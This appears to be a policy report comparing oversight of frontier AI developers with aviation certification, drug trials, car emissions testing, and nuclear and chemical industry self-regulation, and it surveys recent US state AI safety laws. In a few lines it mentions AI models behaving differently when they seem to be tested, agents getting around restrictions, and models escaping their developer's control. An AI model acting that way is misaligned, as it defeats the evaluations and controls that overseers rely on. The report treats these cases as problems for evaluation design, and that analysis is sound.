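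Assigning a new evaluator every year would also waste much of what the last one had learned. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, and Italian auditors serve three-year terms. A non-renewable term of this length would give an AI evaluator time to understand a company without making it compete for the next contract. This would work only if the developer could not end the term early because it disliked the findings.

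Even an honest auditor may change little if nobody acts on the report. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their power. Most AI evaluators report to the developer and the public, and only the developer can stop a release. Better audits would therefore improve what people know about a model sooner than they would improve its safety.

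## Who tests and who judges in aviation, medicine and car making?

In aviation, medicine and car making, a regulator can keep a product off the market, but the companies run most of the safety tests. Employees of aircraft makers check their employers' designs, drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, and car makers measure their own cars' exhaust emissions. Regulators accept this because the companies know the products best and already have the staff and equipment. However, the companies don't write the standards or make the final decision, and the regulator can usually demand the data behind a result.

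### How aircraft makers certify their own designs

A new airliner needs several approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the main ones: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The FAA writes the standards, and if none covers a novel feature, it can write "special conditions" for that design. A company that changes an older design can often seek an amended type certificate, which doesn't require a complete new investigation.

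An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design meets the standards, and the FAA must find that it does. By law, the FAA can delegate much of that judgment to the manufacturer's own employees. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees called "authorized representatives" acted for the FAA when they judged whether part of the aircraft complied.

The fullest account of how delegated certification worked is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA has delegated some certification work for more than 50 years, as have regulators in other countries. The FAA set up its present system in 2005 to leave well-understood, low-risk work to manufacturers and keep its own engineers for new or safety-critical features.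 In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Defenders of delegation can point out that American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. This is evidence that letting a company check its own work doesn't have to lead to disaster, but it is indirect, because airline safety also depends on pilots and maintenance, and an aircraft can fly for decades after its certification.

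### What Boeing's testers knew

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as an update of a design from 1967. In 2013 it had delegated about a third of the certification tasks to Boeing (28 of 87). By November 2016 it had delegated 87% of them (79 of 91).

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing allowed it to act on a reading from just one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. False readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

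Boeing staff had noticed the main dangers years earlier. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative raised the danger of repeated activation.

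The FAA apparently did not learn any of this in time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four authorized representatives knew of the simulator result, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. In 2013, Boeing employees had also planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

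In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

In a Boeing survey of the representatives from November 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Managers at the FAA itself sometimes sided with Boeing over the agency's own technical experts, including when the experts objected to the design of the MAX's rudder cables.

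The committee's staff worked for one political party and examined no manufacturer except Boeing, so their report can't show how well delegation works elsewhere. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions. It found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, and that Boeing's system didn't ensure that the representatives were independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Stricter compliance would therefore not have been enough to prevent the crashes.

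Boeing's testers found the danger in the 737 MAX, but the people who could have refused to certify the plane never received the results. An outside evaluator of an AI model, even one that runs its own tests well, could also be unaware of a danger the developer had found if it never saw the developer's test results.

### What Congress changed

The crashes led to a 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX. In December 2020 Congress passed a reform law that kept delegation in place. According to the Office of Senator Cantwell, the law made the FAA responsible for approving and removing the company employees who act on its behalf. It also barred the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people would behave. The four-second assumption about pilots is an example of such an assumption.

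Elias adds that the law made it illegal to put undue pressure on these employees or give them conflicting work. It also repealed two parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that the FAA must also appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with the manufacturer's representatives throughout certification. Representatives can now take their concerns to these advisers.

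The US Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) also created a temporary expert panel to examine the companies that hold this delegated authority for airliners. It gave the panel 24 members, from the FAA, NASA, unions, airlines and manufacturers, along with two independent experts and a lawyer. Members could vote by majority to enter a company's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. They had to disclose their financial interests in the industry and those of their spouses and dependants.

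The panel's publication rules were much stricter than those in AI. A company could mark a record as a trade secret, but if the panel disagreed, an FAA employee who was not a political appointee decided whether to withhold it. When METR assessed Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic decided what to redact. The FAA had to publish the panel's report, including any dissents, within five days, and explain publicly and in detail why it rejected any recommendation. It could then limit, suspend or end a company's delegated authority.

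Industry still had considerable influence. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so any seven members could block one. Airlines and companies with delegated authority together held eight seats. This power to block recommendations may have kept impractical ideas out of the report, but it also let the companies protect their shared interests.

The reform also depends on the FAA having enough skilled people to use its powers. The inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to do both certification and oversight. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One concerns adding new technology to updated versions of older aircraft, which is how MCAS entered the 737.

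### Drug trials and the outcome named in advance

Drug companies also run most of the tests that regulators use to decide whether a product can be sold. In the United States, a company must send its trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a new drug to people, and the FDA can halt the trial. The company pays for the trial and either runs it or hires a contractor to do so. It then submits the results with data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can repeat the analysis. FDA inspectors can also compare the data with hospital records. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

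Drug companies also pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work. But a company can't negotiate its own fee or take its application to a more lenient American regulator, as it could if it were choosing an auditor.

The public has a separate check on trials through ClinicalTrials.gov, a register created by a 1997 law, where researchers list a trial's design and the outcomes they will measure. They must name the *primary outcome*, the main measure of whether the treatment worked. This stops them from measuring many things and presenting the best result as the one they had been looking for.

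In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for signs that registration had changed trial results. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American public body. Researchers registered all 25 of the trials published from 2000 onwards before publishing the results, but did not do so for any of the 30 published earlier.

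| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, not registered first | Published from 2000, registered first |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

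Kaplan and Irvin tested other explanations. The share of trials using placebos had barely changed, so a switch to comparing drugs with effective treatments doesn't explain the result. Nor does a drop in industry support, since 23 of the 25 newer trials received money or medicines from industry. But routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. All the registered trials were also newer than all the unregistered ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall.

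Twelve of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding by 1996, before the law that created the register, so some of these researchers probably registered after they had begun collecting data. Registering before publication still makes it harder to switch outcomes, but less so than registering before the first patient enrols.

Other studies suggest that registration has a smaller effect. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of similar treatments with one another, which avoids much of the distortion caused by changes over time. Treatments looked better in trials that hadn't registered in advance, with relative odds of a bad outcome about 19% lower. But the result fell just short of statistical significance, so the true difference could be zero. *Trial registration as a safeguard against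 outcome reporting bias and spin*, a study of acupuncture trials, found significant results in similar shares of registered (53%) and unregistered (56%) trials.

Registration may have little effect because many researchers register their trials late. Of the 322 trials that Dechartres and colleagues examined, only 74 were registered by about the time they began. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers trials in digestive and liver medicine from 2017 to 2021, found that a fifth of the registered trials were still being registered retrospectively. AI developers could easily do the same if they were allowed to register a test after seeing a few results.

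### Does the sponsor's money change the result?

Trials that companies pay for tend to favour their products, even with registration and a strong regulator. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined findings from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found a type of product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

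Sponsored studies did better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received the treatment, and the review found no difference on other standard signs of bias. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias therefore probably enters through choices that the standard checks miss, such as what to compare the treatment with or how to interpret the results. Similarly, an AI developer could run a test without technical errors but choose the wrong ability to measure.

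Another, more innocent explanation is that a company spends its money on drugs it expects to work, while a public funder may choose questions whose answers are uncertain. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. On harmful side effects, it found too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. These figures overstate how often trials succeed in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial that finds a useful treatment. But the gap between the two groups fits Cochrane's findings.

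The newer trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study suggest that company funding need not determine a trial's result. Nearly all had some industry support, yet most found no benefit. A public institute supplied most of the funding and often helped run the trials, and the researchers had named the main outcome before publication. The sample is small, but the finding is encouraging for AI, where developers will probably keep paying for much of the testing.

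### The cars that recognised a test

In car making, the regulator wrote the emissions test, and one company designed its cars to detect when they were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a car may emit. Manufacturers ran the official test in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. They sent the results to the EPA, which repeated some of the tests.

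Because the procedure was public and never varied, Volkswagen could write software that detected it. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software identified a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

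Outsiders discovered the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three diesel cars around California with equipment on board to measure emissions. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a laboratory belonging to California's air regulator.

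A spot check that repeated the official test would therefore have missed the fraud, even if someone independent had run it. The researchers succeeded because they changed the test conditions. They also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone could obtain one of its cars. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but they can't access one that a company uses only internally.

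The researchers published their findings in May 2014 but couldn't prove why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that California's regulator found didn't solve the problem. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, only after the regulators, who could block sales, had made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

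The European Union has since made road measurements part of its approval process. Officials had begun work on this before the scandal because they knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in laboratories. From September 2017, new models had to pass a test in ordinary traffic with portable equipment. The rules at first allowed them 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later about one and a half times. A road test is harder for a car's software to recognise because the route and traffic vary, although the rules still limit the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles under which a test is valid.

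Since September 2020, the EU has also let the European Commission, its executive, test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. A car maker can still choose which country's authority to ask for approval, choose and pay a testing firm, and then sell the approved car throughout the union.

Some AI models also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking, whether or not their developers intended it. Varying the test makes sense in both cases but is harder with AI. Engineers know what normal driving looks like, and nitrogen oxides are the same substances on a road as in a laboratory. Nobody has an equally clear description of normal use for an AI model, because the same model can do tasks as different as writing a poem and breaking into a network.

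### Where frontier AI differs

In all these industries, as in frontier AI, the company runs or pays for much of the testing. Frontier AI is unusual because the developer also sets the thresholds, controls access to most of the data and decides whether the result is good enough. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

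The 737 MAX shows that a regulator's formal powers aren't enough. The FAA wrote the rules and could have demanded Boeing's data or refused the certificate, but it lacked the information and sometimes the will to use these powers. An AI regulator would also have to write standards for abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure well. The FAA's special conditions are a partial precedent, because they let the agency set requirements for one new design without waiting for a general standard.

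The table describes the usual arrangements. For cars it uses the European system, and for the other two industries the American one.

| | Airliners | Drugs | Cars | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The FAA | Congress and the FDA | The EU | Developers set their own thresholds, though some laws require a written framework |
| Who runs the test? | Mainly the manufacturer | The drug company or its contractor | The manufacturer or a testing firm | Mainly the developer; outside evaluators run some |
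| Who pays for the test? | The manufacturer | The drug company | The manufacturer | The developer for its own tests; developers, donors or governments for outside ones |
| Who sees the raw data? | The manufacturer, and the FAA if it asks or the manufacturer tells it | The drug company and the FDA | The manufacturer and the authorities; outsiders can also measure cars themselves | The developer, and evaluators to whom it gives access |
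| Who judges the result? | The FAA, often through the manufacturer's employees | The FDA | A national approval authority | The developer's leadership |
| Who can stop the product? | The FAA | The FDA | National authorities and the European Commission | Mainly the developer |

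## When does self-policing work?

In the United States, an aircraft maker or a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new product. AI developers mostly don't, and the federal government relies largely on their promises. Two older industries offer evidence on whether self-policing can work. Since 1979, American nuclear operators have run a system of inspections strict enough to impress their regulator. American chemical companies started a voluntary programme in 1989, and in its early years members cut their pollution no faster than other companies.

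### The case for self-governance

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sets out much of the developers' case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It argues that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but can't replace it. A developer's staff know in detail how they built the model. Few outside organisations can test it rigorously and securely, and experts who understand both AI testing and a field such as biological weapons are scarce. Repeating a large set of tests also takes a lot of time and computing power. The argument about expertise is strong, as OpenAI's tests with the helpful-only version of Astra illustrate.

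Outside access also creates security risks. To repeat a test exactly, an outsider may need techniques or software that reveal trade secrets, and a full description of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. The Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, once they have shown they can protect it. But the developer usually decides what they need, and outsiders can't ask for evidence they don't know about. The FAA, for example, apparently didn't know that Boeing's simulator test had gone so badly.

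Another argument for self-policing is that fixed rules soon go out of date, though an outside body can write flexible rules too. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that testing needs to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Anthropic has already dropped several tests of AI research because its models had beaten the best human scores. A law that named those tests would now force companies to run them for little benefit. Hassabis himself proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September.

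Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. After a serious accident, a company could lose customers and its reputation, and victims could sue. These pressures don't depend on an official foreseeing the danger, but they can fail. Fear of losing its reputation did not keep the auditor Arthur Andersen honest about Enron. The pressures also work only if people can trace the harm to the company, and they are weakest for disasters large enough to bankrupt it.

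The Forum also gives good reasons for outside checks. Outsiders who repeat a test may find mistakes in how the developer ran it, or discover that a small change in a prompt changes the result. They can also catch errors in reasoning, such as "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence". The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results fall close to a threshold, such as Anthropic's private estimate of 1.97. But it lets developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. It would even let a company's own staff do some of the independent assessments, if they were separate enough from the team that ran the original tests.

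### Why Washington chose promises

The US government prefers self-regulation in large part because of competition with China. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the White House had earlier put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails to beat China. By May 2026 officials wanted to understand the security risks of powerful models before release, and the government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models.

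On 29 September, six American companies signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls and independent audits, but the United States kept its self-regulatory approach (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and the commitments are voluntary.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A week later, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A regulator with vague powers could,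 for instance, use a safety rule to punish a company because officials disliked what its model said. This is a reason to define a regulator's powers narrowly, but it doesn't show that companies will keep their promises without a regulator.

Other commentators doubt that self-policing will be enough. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The nuclear industry's experience supports this view.

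### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened the future of every American nuclear operator, however well it ran its plants. The companies' chief executives decided they could deal with regulation and poor performance better together than alone, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, without waiting for the final report of the president's commission on the accident.

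INPO sends its own staff and experienced people from other operators to inspect each plant. They judge how well the plant runs, which is a higher standard than whether it obeys the law. Operators help to develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. If a plant does badly, INPO can take the matter as far as the company's board. Its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a shutdown, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but it had more authority after a review by senior executives.

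INPO's system works without public disclosure of its inspection reports. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons it works, along with tough language, numerical grades, pressure from other companies and insurance rates. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more willing to admit problems, and the grades still matter because the people who see them can act on them.

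Insurance makes a bad inspection expensive. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a plant's rating affects its premium and that insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, operators must also help pay for a very costly accident at another company's plant. The blogger Jack Devanney, a critic of the government regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and believes a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

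INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it. Membership is voluntary, but every plant must obey the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut it down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The study quotes the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

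### Has INPO made reactors safer?

Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and makes today's high levels of safety possible. The United States hasn't had a comparable accident since INPO began, a period in which its roughly 100 reactors have logged about 4,500 reactor-years of operation. If each reactor had a one-in-1,000 chance of such an accident every year, the chance of having none in that time would be only about 1%, compared with 64% if the risk were one in 10,000. The record is therefore good evidence that the yearly risk per reactor is well below one in 1,000.

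The evidence that INPO deserves the credit for the nuclear industry's improvement is much weaker. In 2009, an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that both the industry and the government had greatly raised their standards after Three Mile Island, so their effects are hard to separate. The witness also said that no American commercial plant had injured a member of the public with radiation in more than 50 years, but about 20 of those years came before INPO existed. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the operators' own staff.

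The evidence on reliability is more direct. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Place told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so an operator that follows INPO's advice can become both safer and more profitable. An AI developer that delays a release to improve its safeguards may not gain financially.

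INPO's future is less certain. Only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed under close government inspection, and nobody knows how well it would last without such inspection.

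### What Responsible Care achieved

The chemical industry's programme also followed a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

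Responsible Care listed what companies had to manage but set no specific targets. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could technically comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so.

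King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using the emissions that American law required factories to report. Their data covered 1987 to 1996 and included 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

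Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same business. From 1990, non-members' average annual cut in emissions was about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' was only about 2 points larger. Total emissions nearly halved over the period, so members could cite industry-wide progress that the programme may have done little to cause. King and Lenox suggest the programme might have helped by drawing public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

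Members also improved more slowly than similar companies, but this result is less certain. It isn't statistically significant when companies are compared only with themselves over time, partly because few joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

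*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems for self-regulation programmes. Bad performers join to improve their image, members promise more effort than they make, and companies that do nothing still benefit from the industry's better reputation. King and Lenox add that a shared badge can be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies harder to tell apart. An AI accord could have this effect if the public treated every signatory as equally careful.

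The chemical industry later accepted outside checks. Responding to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the association had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Basta later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable" in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report for the claim that his work with Lenox directly helped the programme. These sources show that the rules became stricter, but not that members' emissions then fell faster. Responsible Care is therefore better evidence that self-assessment can fail than that certification fixes it.

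### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had a poor history of compliance.

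Surveillance helps while threats don't. A plausible reason is that a company that makes a promise to avoid a penalty has what it wanted once the threat passes, whereas regular inspection gives it a continuing reason to keep the promise. Facilities that committed willingly may also have been better run to begin with. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. Self-regulation is also least useful for the companies that most need to improve.

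### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

The nuclear and chemical programmes differed in four ways that probably affected their success.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Shared reputation and shared accident costs | Shared reputation | Shared reputation, but intense competition |
| Credible regulator | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution law, but not the programme | Federal testing relies mainly on companies' agreement |
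| Measurable outcomes | Shutdowns, output and inspection grades | Emissions that companies had to report by law | No agreed measure of danger; companies report most incidents themselves |
| Power to expel | Expulsion would put a plant's insurance at risk | The association never used it | Little practical cost to leaving a voluntary body |

AI developers share a fate to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* traces INPO's authority to nuclear operators' recognition that they, too, shared a fate. But regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so one could lend staff to inspect another without helping a rival. An AI developer that lent staff to inspect a competitor might reveal how it trains its own models, and it might win customers if the inspection delayed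 the competitor's release.

Self-policing also requires companies to be able to put pressure on one another, even when one company's accident would hurt them all. Suppose six developers would share the damage from an accident equally, and one of them could reduce the expected damage by $6 billion by spending $2 billion on a precaution. That developer would save only $1 billion itself, so it has no financial reason to act. The other five would save $5 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to insist on the precaution. INPO gives nuclear operators a way to insist, but AI developers have nothing as strong.

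A credible federal regulator is also largely missing. Government experts can test some models before release, but mainly because developers agree to it. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that regular inspection of every leading developer would make voluntary promises more reliable, even if inspectors rarely punished anyone.

Both self-policing and outside enforcement are harder without agreed measures. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law made companies report their emissions in a standard form, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers could start with something simpler to measure than catastrophic risk, such as how often their agents get around a restriction per million tasks. Comparing companies on this rate would be fair only if they all looked equally hard for these cases.

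Expulsion works only if membership is worth having. A developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could still sell its models. The Forum would also have to be careful about punishing members, because competition law often restricts how far rival companies can penalise one another. Insurers could make membership more valuable, as they do for INPO, by charging more to cover developers that refused inspections or did badly in them. This would have less effect on a developer that could afford to go without insurance, and none on foreign companies that never joined.

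## What do laws and the White House accord require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. All three let developers write their own safety frameworks and choose their own tests. But a large developer must publish its framework, follow it and report serious incidents, or the state's attorney general can sue. Of the three laws, only the Illinois one calls for an outside auditor. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for one, but it carries no penalties.

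### Which developers do the state laws cover?

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

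The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same two tests. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A 2026 amendment cut both maximums by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

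| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
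| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed law by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The engrossed bill, an earlier version, gives the same start date for the duty to publish a framework.

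A company below the revenue line must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a small company with a very capable model could break these rules without facing those fines. California's legislators noted in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

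### Why California chose to "trust but verify"

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California chose to require more evidence first. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they say.

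This approach avoids naming particular tests, which would soon make the law out of date. Other governments can also learn from it. SB 53 made it a legal duty for major developers to publish their frameworks. The legislature observed that they already did so voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but the law doesn't authorise it to inspect a developer, test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general could seek such evidence in a lawsuit, but only after finding grounds to sue. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but argue that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that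 the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The report's contributors disclose ties to both sides of this arrangement. Since finishing work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services. A member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

### What the developer still decides

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. These include setting thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights and managing the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't specify the thresholds, the tests or how much effort the developer must put into elicitation. A developer could apparently comply by describing an undemanding approach to all ten.

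New York's law is slightly stricter, because it requires developers' frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The state's new office can make rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to make vague frameworks harder to publish, but the law doesn't expressly let the office choose the tests or the thresholds.

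The states define which risks a framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only much larger disasters, so the legal definition includes harms that a company's own definition may leave out.

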